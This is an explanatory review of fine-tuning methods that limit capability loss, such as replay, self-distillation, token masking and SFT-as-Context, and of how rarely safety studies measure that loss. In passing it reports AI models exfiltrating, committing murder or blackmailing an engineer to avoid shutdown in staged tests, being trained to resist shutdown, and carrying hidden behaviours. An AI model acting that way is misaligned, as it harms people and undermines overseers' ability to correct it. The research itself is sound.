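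The method worked well for learning several tasks in a row. After training in sequence on the tasks in TRACE, a benchmark covering several languages, specialist subjects, arithmetic and programming, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 48.4 per cent accuracy with this method, 23.0 per cent with ordinary full fine-tuning, and 41.3 per cent with a version of LoRA that keeps the additions for different tasks orthogonal.

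The chat model kept some of its earlier abilities better than others. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 46.6 to 47.7 per cent, and its score on reading questions in several languages rose from 23.5 to 35.8. Its score on school arithmetic fell from 26.1 to 7.7 per cent, a loss of about 70 per cent, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 40.2 to 34.2, although Nayak and colleagues describe the general abilities as preserved. Part of the arithmetic loss could come from a change in answer format, since many of the training tasks call for short answers. They report no scores on these tests for ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much larger the loss would have been without their method. In judged comparisons of helpfulness, their model did worse than the original in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent after ordinary full fine-tuning.

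The method also has practical drawbacks. Nayak and colleagues found that performance drops sharply if the developer protects the wrong number of directions, and decomposing every matrix in a large model takes a lot of computation.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also limit the change after training, by mixing the original and fine-tuned weights:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × original weights + t × fine-tuned weights

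With LoRA, mixing the original and fine-tuned weights means multiplying BA by t. As in the two-weight example, an equal mix (t = 1/2) should cut the damage to old abilities to about a quarter. On the new task, the model may still assign higher probability to right answers than to wrong ones, though by a smaller margin.

In Abro and Tahir's comparison, the best evidence for averaging, a simple average reversed 76 per cent of the damage. But averaging may also weaken what the model has just learned. A trained behaviour that must appear every time could suffer from a drop in probability that would not affect a benchmark score, so the developer has to measure that behaviour again at each value of t.

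Merging models that have learned different tasks is harder. Nayak and colleagues tested two merging methods on classification tasks with T5-Large, an older language model. The methods averaged 43.1 and 37.1 per cent over five tasks, compared with 75.9 for subspace training, and both fell below 7 per cent over fifteen. These merges combined several sets of new skills, whereas averaging a chat model with its own fine-tuned version involves only one. Trying several values of t on a finished model requires more testing but no further training.

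## Does mixing in general or self-written data prevent the loss?

Mixing a model's own answers to general prompts into the training data can prevent most of the capability loss and keep the new behaviour. In the best-controlled test, this worked on one benchmark, and only when the model being trained had written the answers and the researchers had mixed them in from the start. Changing the target answers or the loss function also helps, but the model usually learns the new behaviour less well.

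### How replay works

Most methods that limit weight changes leave old abilities out of the training loss. Replay puts them back by adding general examples to the narrow training set:

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on replay examples

λ sets the weight of the replay examples. Many developers instead shuffle the replay and fine-tuning examples together, so the share of replay examples determines their weight.

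Developers often keep a model's original training data private, but a language model can write a substitute to mix in. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2019 method, LAMOL, that rehearsed earlier tasks on examples the model had generated. Self-Synthesized Rehearsal, from 2024, prompted the model with a few examples to imitate, then refined the outputs and kept a varied selection.

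The gradient shows why it matters who writes the replay answers. If a share f of the answers continues with a certain token, and the model gives that token a probability of p, the average upward pull on the token's score is:

pull = f − p

Suppose a model opens its answers to a general question with "The" 70 per cent of the time. If it writes the replay answers itself, about 70 per cent of them also open with "The". The strength of replay's pull is the difference between these two rates, which starts at zero, so replay leaves the model unchanged. If the narrow training raises the model's rate to 90 per cent, replay pulls it back with a strength of 0.2. If a different model wrote the replay answers and opened only 20 per cent of them with "The", replay would pull the model away from its original behaviour with a strength of 0.5 from the first step.

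Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) state in *Forgetting in Language Models* that training on text sampled from the original model has, on average, the same gradient as a penalty on KL(old to new) measured on that text. *RL's Razor* found that the same divergence, measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting.

### A controlled test of replay

De la Fuente and Conmy's alignment experiment is the most direct test on a current chat model. Training Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus had curbed its misbehaviour but lowered its GPQA score by about 20 points. To prevent this loss, they had the original Qwen3-32B answer 2,956 generic prompts, unrelated to the target behaviour, with its usual long reasoning. They then shuffled these answers into the training data, so that about 23 per cent of the examples were Qwen's own, and trained for one epoch.

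| Training | GPQA accuracy | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Opus answers only, LoRA | 0.480 | 0.018–0.027 |
| Opus answers with replay, LoRA | 0.687 | 0.040 |
| Opus answers only, full fine-tuning | 0.505 | 0.013 |
| Opus answers with replay, full fine-tuning | 0.652 | 0.048 |
| Opus answers first, replay afterwards | 0.712 | 0.410 |

With LoRA, replay recovered 94 per cent of the lost GPQA accuracy, averaged over three seeds. The spread across seeds was about 2.5 points, so the remaining gap to the original model is well within the noise. With full fine-tuning, replay recovered about 75 per cent in a single run. The parse rate in that run rose from about 71 to 96 per cent, so much of the gain came from the model finishing its answers again.

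Misbehaviour was slightly more common with replay than without it, but the difference is hard to interpret. De la Fuente and Conmy found that these rates drift between evaluation sessions. In one case, an apparent gap of 0.083 between two models shrank to 0.002 when they tested both in the same session.

To check whether any general data would prevent the loss, they had Claude Sonnet answer the same 2,956 prompts, also with long reasoning. They recorded in advance a prediction that these answers would fail, because Sonnet is also a different model from Qwen. GPQA accuracy was 38.9 per cent with Sonnet's answers and 71.7 per cent with Qwen's, and the parse rates were 52.5 and 99.0 per cent. Misbehaviour was rare in both cases, at 1.0 and 1.5 per cent respectively.

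Because the prompts were identical, neither the choice of topics nor the extra training steps can explain the benefit of replay. Sonnet's answers left the model about 9 points below its score without any replay, possibly because they added more off-model text. The comparison used one seed and Sonnet was the only outside writer, so a writer closer to Qwen might have done better.

### Why replay has to come early

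When replay came after the Opus answers (last row of the table), GPQA accuracy recovered fully, but misbehaviour returned to about the original rate. This result comes from an older run that started from a different trained model than the other runs. The paper also reports one component of the result, the murder rate, as 0.353 in one place and 0.48 in another. Both figures are far above the 0.054 that the model reached with replay from the start.

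The difference comes from which examples contribute to the gradient at each point in training. If the model trains on the Opus answers first and Qwen's answers afterwards, the loss in the second stage includes no examples of the new behaviour, and replay moves the model back towards its original behaviour. Mixing the two sets keeps examples of the new behaviour in the loss throughout training.

The recovery runs described earlier, in which a short period of training on a model's own replies restored its mathematics, may restore the score by undoing the fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy observed this kind of undoing when they continued to train two published versions of the alignment-trained model on generic answers. At the worst point, misbehaviour had returned 88 per cent of the way to its original rate in the version trained on Opus-style answers alone, and 39 per cent in a version that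 had first trained on synthetic documents about the intended philosophy. Each figure comes from a single run. Mixing in replay from the start also seemed to make the trained behaviour last longer, though how much depended on the choice of replay prompts.

The main limitation of the replay result is that it rests on GPQA, so it does not show whether replay also protects mathematics, programming or instruction following, which decline most in other studies. De la Fuente and Conmy add that the model may still reason badly on prompts that resemble the Opus training data, which they did not test. This is a real possibility, because in the earlier experiment with labelled replies, mathematics got worse only under the teacher's label. Replay could likewise confine the damage to prompts that resemble the Opus data, while GPQA tests a different kind.

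### Replay without the original data

Marek and colleagues studied self-written replay mostly in very small models. They trained a model with two million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them and a variant of addition. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When it generated examples of the earlier tasks before each stage and also trained on those, it forgot nothing. In a model with 205 million weights, trained on general web text and then on mathematics, self-written text preserved old abilities about as well as the real pretraining data.

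The same study also found a limit to what replay can do. A model can store only a limited amount of information, by recent estimates 2 to 4 bits per weight. The study trained two copies of a model with six million weights on English, then on Spanish. The copy pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The copy pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other, even with replay. Qwen3-8B was pretrained on about 4,500 tokens per weight. But a few thousand examples contain little new information, so this limit probably matters more for large updates than for small-scale fine-tuning.

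Replay also let the small models train quickly at a high learning rate with little forgetting. Without replay, a low learning rate reduced forgetting but took many more steps to reach the same loss on Spanish.

Chat models usually learn to write only the assistant's side of a conversation, so they may not be able to produce realistic prompts. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens every text, and it produced text like its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage about Cinderella and the start of a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and compared two ways of using replay text. One trains the model to predict the text in the ordinary way. The other adds a KL penalty, which penalizes differences between the full next-token probabilities of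 the original and fine-tuned models at every position.

The KL penalty removed almost all forgetting, whether the text came from the model itself or from the published training data of Olmo 3. Ordinary training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. This fits the failure of Sonnet's answers, since in both cases the model was trained to reproduce text it had not written. The KL penalty may avoid this problem because it trains the model to match the original model's probabilities on the text, not to reproduce the text itself. However, Marek and colleagues measured forgetting only on multiple-choice tests.

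Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, used models to generate prompts as well as answers. They collected 100,000 plausible user requests by giving Llama-3-70B-Instruct the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote three answers to every request, and the three models scored all nine to select the best. The final training set was 83 per cent this replay data and 17 per cent medical questions.

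The average score over MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and hard MATH problems was 39.00 before training and 39.21 after training with the synthesised replay. When eight public instruction sets were used instead, the average ranged from 35.91 to 38.81. Most of the variation came from MATH, which fell from 23.3 to as low as 15.4 with public data but stayed at 23.3 with the synthesised set. The average was 38.81 when Llama wrote a single answer to each request and 39.06 when it chose the best of three answers it had written.

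Answers from other models did no harm here, unlike Sonnet's. One likely reason is the learning rate of 0.000001, which is so low that even the worst public set reduced scores by only about three points. Ding and Wang report no run without replay, so it is unclear how much loss there was to prevent. They also report no medical scores, although they conclude that the method improves performance on the new task.

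### Replay when tasks follow one another

A developer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly can replay earlier tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the replayed answers should come from the data set or from the model. They trained three chat models with seven or eight billion weights on the eight tasks of TRACE, with 5,000 examples per task. After each task, they had the current model answer prompts from all earlier tasks, selected the best answers with a scoring rule, and added them to the data for the next task.

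Loss here means the average drop in accuracy on each earlier task between the end of its own training stage and the end of the sequence. Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.9 points without replay. Replaying correct answers from the data set at a budget of 1 per cent reduced the loss to 4.3 points, and replaying the model's own best answers, 50 per stage, reduced it to 2.3. Final accuracy was 55.0 per cent without replay, 62.6 per cent with data-set answers and 65.5 per cent with the model's own. At a budget of 10 per cent, the losses were 1.4 points with data-set answers and 0.7 with the model's own, and final accuracy was practically the same.

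Yan Chen and colleagues then replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best. The loss rose to 3.5 points, more than with data-set answers at the same budget. Since the worst answers also came from the model, this result is evidence against the claim in their summary that the on-policy source of the answers is what matters. Self-written replay needs some check on quality when the model often gets the task wrong. Another version ranked answers by the probability the model had given them, which needs no reference answers. It did about as well overall but worse on one arithmetic task, where the model assigned high probability to wrong answers.

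The experiment covers only tasks that were part of the fine-tuning, and replay included prompts from each of them, so it does not show whether the models kept their general abilities.

### Self-distillation

Unlike replay, which only adds other examples to the new training data, self-distillation changes the training targets. Ordinary SFT treats the given token as right and every other token as equally wrong, even when several would be acceptable. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is shown the correct answer, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens become the targets.

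Shenfeld and other researchers proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in 2026. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe its steps as follows:

1. The student, the model in training, sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly changing copy of the student, sees the question together with the correct answer from the data set.
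3. Both models give their next-token probabilities at every position of the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, and the cycle starts again.

The training text is on-policy because the student has just generated it. Step 3 is the weak point because, if the student's answer is badly wrong, the teacher has to score text it would never have generated, and its probabilities may be a poor guide. Generating a new answer at every training step also takes time.

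Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the student's answer with the correct one from the data set, a method they call gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). At each position, the loss is KL(teacher ‖ student). This would equal the ordinary SFT loss if the teacher put all its probability on the given token, but in practice the teacher spreads it across tokens. Suppose the next word in the correct answer is "begin", and the student gives "begin" a probability of 0.3 and "start" 0.6. SFT keeps lowering the probability of "start" towards zero. A teacher that has seen the answer might give "begin" 0.8 and "start" 0.15, so GCD stops lowering "start" at 0.15, and the student learns to prefer "begin" without unlearning a good alternative.

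The table gives results, in per cent, for the study's two chat models after training on tool use. Old abilities are measured as the average score on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and IFEval.

| Model | Method | Tool use | Old abilities | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 34.0 | 64.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 60.8 | 59.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDFT | 55.7 | 61.7 | 41.2 |
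| Qwen2.5-3B | GCD | 66.3 | 59.7 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 52.6 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 66.0 | 64.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SDFT | 35.1 | 66.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCD | 67.0 | 64.8 | 47.8 |

GCD mainly improves learning. It preserved old abilities about as well as SFT in the Qwen model and slightly better in the Llama model, but instruction following fell substantially in both. SDFT preserved more. The Llama model trained with SDFT retained its old abilities perfectly, but this is of little use because it became worse at tool use, the skill it was being taught. Unsuitable settings may explain part of that decline, since Joshi and colleagues found that SDFT and SFT taught tool use equally well once the settings for both were tuned.

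Yan Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with SDFT, which they describe as SFT with an added penalty for moving away from the teacher. It caused the least forgetting of all their methods, with Qwen2.5-7B losing only 1.0 point on earlier tasks. But it scored 27.8 on summarising meetings, compared with 59.2 for SFT. Staying close to the original model is a drawback when the new task requires a large change.

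### Having the student write the answers

A developer can also have the student write the training answers, which avoids off-model text. In the experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, this protected GPQA scores but weakened the traits.

The larger alignment experiment gave the same result. De la Fuente and Conmy had Qwen3-32B write its own training answers in line with the philosophy of impermanence. After training on them, the model had a GPQA accuracy of 0.606, compared with 0.480 after training on Opus-written answers, and a misbehaviour rate of 0.121. Adding replay data to the Opus-written answers gave better results on both measures with every seed. Opus's answers evidently taught the behaviour more effectively than the model's own, and a modest amount of replay was enough to contain their side effects.

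A loss of about 9 points remains, perhaps because Qwen wrote the answers under instructions to apply an unfamiliar philosophy, which made them unlike its normal output. The TESSY method described earlier is a compromise, but both models must take turns writing parts of every answer.

### Masking or down-weighting surprising tokens

The largest gradients come from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so a developer can reduce the influence of those tokens without changing the answers. The simplest way to do this is the 5 per cent mask described earlier, which with LoRA recovered about 15 points of GPQA accuracy and kept misbehaviour rare. It needs no extra data and only one extra pass through the training set.

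Since masking and replay each worked, de la Fuente and Conmy combined them, masking only the Opus tokens. GPQA accuracy was 0.657, no better than with replay alone. Misbehaviour rose to 0.140, probably because masking the most surprising tokens also removed part of what taught the intended behaviour.

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), a method from Lin and colleagues, reduces the weight of difficult tokens gradually. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version it used:

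weight = the larger of e^(−ℓ/τ) and 0.01

Here ℓ is the token's loss, −log p, and τ is a typical loss for the current batch. The minimum weight of 0.01 keeps the hardest tokens from dropping out of training. If τ is 1, the weight equals the token's probability. In the Australian example, ordinary SFT pulls on the scores of "Canberra" and "mate" with strengths of 0.2 and 0.9. TALR multiplies these by the tokens' probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 0.16 and 0.09, so "mate" no longer dominates the update. The model still learns "mate", but slowly at first. The pull on it grows to 0.25 once its probability reaches 0.5.

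The example also shows a drawback of methods that discount surprising tokens. The training was meant to teach the model to use "mate", but these methods cannot distinguish another writer's mannerisms from the behaviour the developer wants.

Lin and colleagues compared TALR with four other methods: an L2 penalty, LoRA, averaging the old and new model weights, and FLOW, which gives more weight to whole examples on which the original model already has low loss. TALR best balanced performance on the new task with general ability, but no method removed the trade-off between them.

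An independent comparison supports that conclusion. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B after training on Galician, a language of north-western Spain. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the trained model beat the original, adjusted for ties, so the original scores 50 per cent. The last two columns give changes in percentage points, and the average covers HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU.

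| Method | Win rate in Galician | IFEval | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.0 | −25.1 | −14.3 |
| SFT with a low learning rate | 77.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| L2 penalty | 92.0 | −39.2 | −18.6 |
| LoRA | 90.5 | −45.6 | −13.4 |
| FLOW | 90.0 | −15.6 | −12.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 85.5 | −26.6 | −15.1 |
| TALR | 77.5 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| Masking surprising tokens (STM) | 81.5 | −4.1 | −1.0 |
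| Weighting tokens by probability (DFT) | 80.0 | +5.2 | +2.4 |

Methods with a win rate above 85 per cent lost 12 to 19 points on the old tests, while those with win rates of 77.5 to 81.5 per cent lost almost nothing. The methods in the second group all either reduce the influence of surprising tokens or lower the learning rate. TALR did no better than a low learning rate. On a second model it did worse, with a win rate of 93.0 per cent and an average loss of 3.8 points, compared with 94.0 per cent and 1.8 points for the low learning rate. With masking or DFT, Qwen3-4B learned slightly more than with a low learning rate and forgot about the same amount or less.

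The poor results for the L2 penalty, LoRA and averaging conflict with some of the evidence on weight changes. These methods did not protect the model automatically. Each depends on a strength or learning rate that the developer chooses, and a different choice might have given better results.

### Letting the original model write the final answer

The remaining approach works around the damage rather than preventing it. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) keep both the original and the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model answers the user's question. The original model then receives the question and this answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the reply that the user sees. The method needs no training and no access to the weights.

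Tang and colleagues tested it on 19 pairs of models: eight for mathematics, eight for programming and three for estimating the nutritional content of meals. The table shows average scores in per cent, except for the nutrition error, where lower is better.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
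| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, programming models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA), programming models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition error | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Nutrition, reply in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The combination kept nearly all of both the new skill and the old ones. Some tasks need both at once, such as solving a mathematics problem in lowercase letters only. On such problems, the original models met both requirements 21.1 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned models 15.1 per cent and the combination 30.7 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two separate models' answers would have reached only 27.2 per cent. One of the fine-tuned models had trained on LIMO, which has 817 examples, so the benefit extends to small-scale fine-tuning.

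Seeing the question a second time does not explain the result. When the original model was given its own first answer as context, its nutrition error stayed at 36.6. When the fine-tuned model was given its own first answer, it still replied in the user's language only 1.3 per cent of the time. The wording of the instruction matters. Leaving out a reminder of the original task lowered compliance on the mathematics problems with formatting rules from 45.8 to 36.1 per cent.

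The method can also transfer a skill to a stronger model. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a nutrition error of 17.4, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had an error of 16.5. When Gemini was given Qwen's answers, its error fell to 14.1.

The main drawback is that every question requires running two models. In mathematics and programming, the second reply was short and added at most 13 per cent to the number of generated tokens. In nutrition, where the first answers were brief, the second reply roughly tripled the total for English meals.

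Tang and colleagues also found a case where the original models relied too much on the answers they were given. They collected answers to harmful requests from models altered to remove refusals, then gave those answers to the original models. With these answers, the original models complied with 62 per cent of the requests, compared with 17 per cent on their own and 71 per cent for the altered models. A developer therefore cannot count on the original model's safety training to filter what the fine-tuned one writes.

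Unlike replay, SFT-as-Context isn't meant to protect the fine-tuned weights, and it leaves them as damaged as before. It can still suit a company that only needs good final answers, such as accurate nutrition estimates. It doesn't meet the needs of a safety researcher building a model organism, who needs one set of weights with both the flaw and the model's normal abilities.

### Costs and benefits of the remedies

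The table compares each remedy with ordinary SFT in the same experiment. The rows come from different models and tests, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Extra data | Extra cost | Retention gained | Target performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written replay from the start | 2,956 generic prompts | Writing the answers; about 30% more training | GPQA 0.480 → 0.687 | Misbehaviour about 0.02 → 0.04 |
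| Self-written replay afterwards | Generic prompts | Writing the answers; a second training run | GPQA 0.480 → 0.712 | Nearly all: misbehaviour back to 0.41 |
| Replay with a KL penalty | Self-written or public text | Running the original model during training | Almost the whole loss on multiple-choice tests | No figure reported |
| Synthesised replay | 100,000 self-written prompts | Nine answers per prompt, each scored three times | Average 0.2 above the original model; no run without replay | Not reported |
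| On-policy replay of earlier tasks | 50 old prompts per stage | Writing and scoring answers | Loss on earlier tasks 13.9 → 2.3 points | None on average |
| SDFT, Qwen2.5-3B | None | A new answer at every step; a teacher copy | Average loss 4.7 → 2.7 points | 5 points in tool use |
| GCD, Qwen2.5-3B | None | A teacher copy | None | None: 5 points gained in tool use |
| Student writes the answers | None | Writing the answers | GPQA 0.480 → 0.606 | Misbehaviour about 0.02 → 0.12 |
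| Masking 5% of tokens | None | One pass through the data | GPQA 0.480 → 0.633 | Misbehaviour about 0.02 → 0.04 |
| TALR, Qwen3-4B | None | Very little | Average loss 14.3 → 0.9 points | Win rate 89.0 → 77.5% |
| SFT-as-Context, mathematics models | None | Two models for every question | IFEval 52.7 → 69.8 | AIME 56.0 → 53.8 |

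## How often do safety studies leave the loss unmeasured?

There seems to be no systematic audit of how many safety papers test the general capabilities of the models they fine-tune, so the rate is unknown, but some papers do omit such tests. In the clearest case, a published model had lost about a third of its GPQA score, and the paper that introduced it apparently reported no test that could have revealed the loss.

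Existing audits do not measure how often safety studies leave this loss unmeasured. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines whether academic papers report which version of a model they evaluated and how they prompted it. It names two closely related studies: a 2024 audit by the Center for AI Safety, which compared claims about safety with the evidence behind them, and a 2025 review of the design of 445 benchmarks. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) is closer to the question. It describes capability as "often neglected" in the literature on fine-tuning and safety, though that phrase doesn't give a rate. "Capability" there also seems to mean mainly accuracy on the task that the fine-tuning teaches, and neglecting that is different from leaving old abilities untested.

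### The Model-Spec Midtraining case

In May 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues published *Model Spec Midtraining*, which presents a two-stage method for teaching a model to follow a written specification. In the first stage, Qwen3-32B trains on synthetic documents about the specification, in this case the philosophy of impermanence. In the second, it trains on Claude Opus's answers, as described earlier. Li and colleagues compared the full method with the second stage alone and released the weights of both resulting models.

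De la Fuente and Conmy say the paper reports no capability evaluations of these models. They are unlikely to have overlooked an evaluation, because Li gave feedback on a draft of their study. De la Fuente and Conmy ran GPQA Diamond on both models and repeated the misbehaviour tests. The figures are percentages, and those for the original model come from separate test sessions.

| Model | GPQA | Exfiltration | Murder | Average misbehaviour |
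|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | about 70 | 40–45 | 40–46 | 40–46 |
| Second stage only | 46.0 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| Both stages | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 4.3 |

If each model answered each of the 198 questions once, the fall from 70 to 46 is about five standard errors, far too large to be noise. The relative loss is 34 per cent, well into the range that Thede and colleagues call catastrophic. The model that went through both stages lost 19 per cent. The two trained models differ by only about two standard errors, so the evidence that the synthetic documents protect capability is weaker.

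The full pipeline that Li and colleagues proposed did better than its second stage alone on GPQA as well as on average misbehaviour, so leaving out GPQA did not make their method look better by comparison. However, readers of the paper could not have known that both models had become much worse at science questions.

Li and colleagues mixed general instruction data into the second stage as a precaution, but this recovered little of the loss. When de la Fuente and Conmy repeated that stage, GPQA accuracy was 48 per cent without the general data and 51 per cent with a reconstructed version of it. Replay of Qwen's own answers later recovered most of the loss. Another team was able to discover the loss because Li and colleagues had released the weights.

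### What other studies report

Five other studies show how much reporting varies. They were hand-picked as prominent or closely related work, so the proportions among them can't be generalized to the field. Some also combine SFT with other kinds of training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for training data that would stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours for researchers to practise detecting. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave three small chat models 11 different personas, including a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and a malicious one.

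The two remaining studies include a capability check in their design. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to counter ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, and rejected methods that clearly damaged general capabilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a benchmark for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

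| Study | General benchmarks | Answer form | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None, according to de la Fuente and Conmy | – | GPQA 70 → 46 and 57, measured later |
| Kutasov and colleagues | None among the results discussed in the text | – | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Four instruction-following tests, on 3 of 56 models | Free-form | 95.4% of the original score kept, on average |
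| Maiya and colleagues | MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC, for 3 of 11 personas | Multiple choice | MMLU, loving persona: Llama 67.4 → 65.3, Qwen 74.1 → 74.4, Gemma 60.6 → 59.2 |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval | Both | IFEval lower in all ten main runs |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | ARC and GSM8K among them | Both | Change in score, with a 95% interval |

The results Kutasov and colleagues discuss concern behaviour in the dilemmas, knowledge of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and an automated assessment of alignment. Most of the other studies did include a test, but it is unclear whether it could have detected a capability loss.

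### Tests that can miss a loss

Maiya and colleagues conclude that their training has "little to no effect" on general capabilities. All five of their tests are multiple-choice, with no written reasoning, and four of them together showed little of the damage from Joshi and colleagues' bar-examination training. The tests could therefore have missed a similar loss in mathematics or instruction following. Maiya and colleagues call their evaluation initial and suggest adding programming, creative writing and tasks for agents.

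Maiya and colleagues attribute the only notable losses on these tests to the malicious persona, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by 6.8 points with the flourishing persona and 7.3 with the loving one. Both falls are at least four times the standard error of the difference. Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by more than ten points with the same two personas, which may reflect how the original model handled the test format more than a new ability.

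The error they give for MMLU, about 3.3 points, may also make losses look less certain than they are. A test of about 200 questions would have an error that large, but the error for the full test is about 0.4, so 3.3 could be the average error for a single subject. If they ran the whole test, Llama's fall from 67.4 to 64.1 with the flourishing persona is a small but real loss.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose more sensitive tests, which include instruction following, one of the abilities that fine-tuning damages most easily. But the four tests include no mathematics or science, and the three models tested had all learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. Half of the study's 56 models had learned it from chat transcripts written by Claude, which is SFT on another model's answers, and none of those was tested for capability loss. Their training was fairly gentle, with one epoch of LoRA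 at a learning rate of 0.00002, so the loss may well be small.

The same study shows why it helps to check for more than the behaviour being trained. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models for anything unplanned. In 20.3 per cent of them, the model finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these came from models trained with KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples, because a bug had put user messages among the good ones. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in a targeted test of the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent. When they compared the corrected models with the original, they still found invented facts and off-topic tangents, which they regard as normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning.

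A test can also cover the right abilities and still be too lenient. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. The interval for a score p on n questions is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose the original model passes 150 of the 200 IFEval prompts, or 75 per cent, with an interval of 69.0 to 81.0. If a trained model passes 125, or 62.5 per cent, its interval is 55.8 to 69.2. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the method passes despite a loss of 12.5 points. An ordinary test of the difference would have detected this loss, which is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would usually detect even smaller losses.

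In the ten main runs, the best methods left MMLU scores unchanged or higher in eight cases and GSM8K scores in seven. IFEval scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was small enough to pass Chen, Wen and Kirchner's capability check, but if training had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The runs share five original models, so they are not fully independent, but a real loss in instruction following is still the most likely explanation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe general capability as largely preserved in their abstract, but acknowledge in an appendix that their check rules out a collapse and does not show that capability is unchanged.

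*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a stricter threshold, flagging any model whose capability score falls by more than five points. It also excludes a capability test from cross-domain comparisons if the fine-tuning data covered the same subject. This matters because a model trained on mathematics may improve on GSM8K while getting worse at everything else.

### Coherence filters

Researchers who study emergent misalignment commonly have a judge model rate whether each answer makes sense, and discard answers with low ratings. This filtering is useful because fine-tuned models can produce incoherent text, and automated safety judgements become unreliable when they do, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

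A coherence filter is a poor substitute for a capability test. It checks only answers to the study's own questions, which are often open-ended and need little knowledge or calculation. A fluent answer can pass even if it contains a wrong fact or a faulty calculation. The filter also removes the most visibly damaged answers from the results, so a reader cannot tell whether the model has become less coherent unless the researchers report how many answers they discarded.

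Maiya and colleagues measured both coherence and benchmark scores, and their results show how far the two can diverge. A judge compared answers from the trained Llama model with answers from the original model when it was told to play the same persona. Averaged over the personas, the judge found the trained model more coherent in 89.2 per cent of comparisons. Yet with the malicious persona, Llama's score fell by 13.5 points on MMLU and 17.3 on ARC. That persona's instructions encourage plausible but misleading advice, so the model may still be able to give the right answers. A coherence judge would be unlikely to notice the drop, whether it came from lost capability or from the persona.

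### When leaving out the test is reasonable

Researchers fine-tune many models only to answer a narrow scientific question. De la Fuente and Conmy report GPQA scores for the models they trained to care about animals or resist shutdown, but not for those they trained to put answers in a box. The boxing experiment tests whether a habit spreads from mathematics to other questions, such as requests for gift suggestions. A somewhat lower GPQA score would hardly affect the conclusion, and nobody is likely to use these models in practice.

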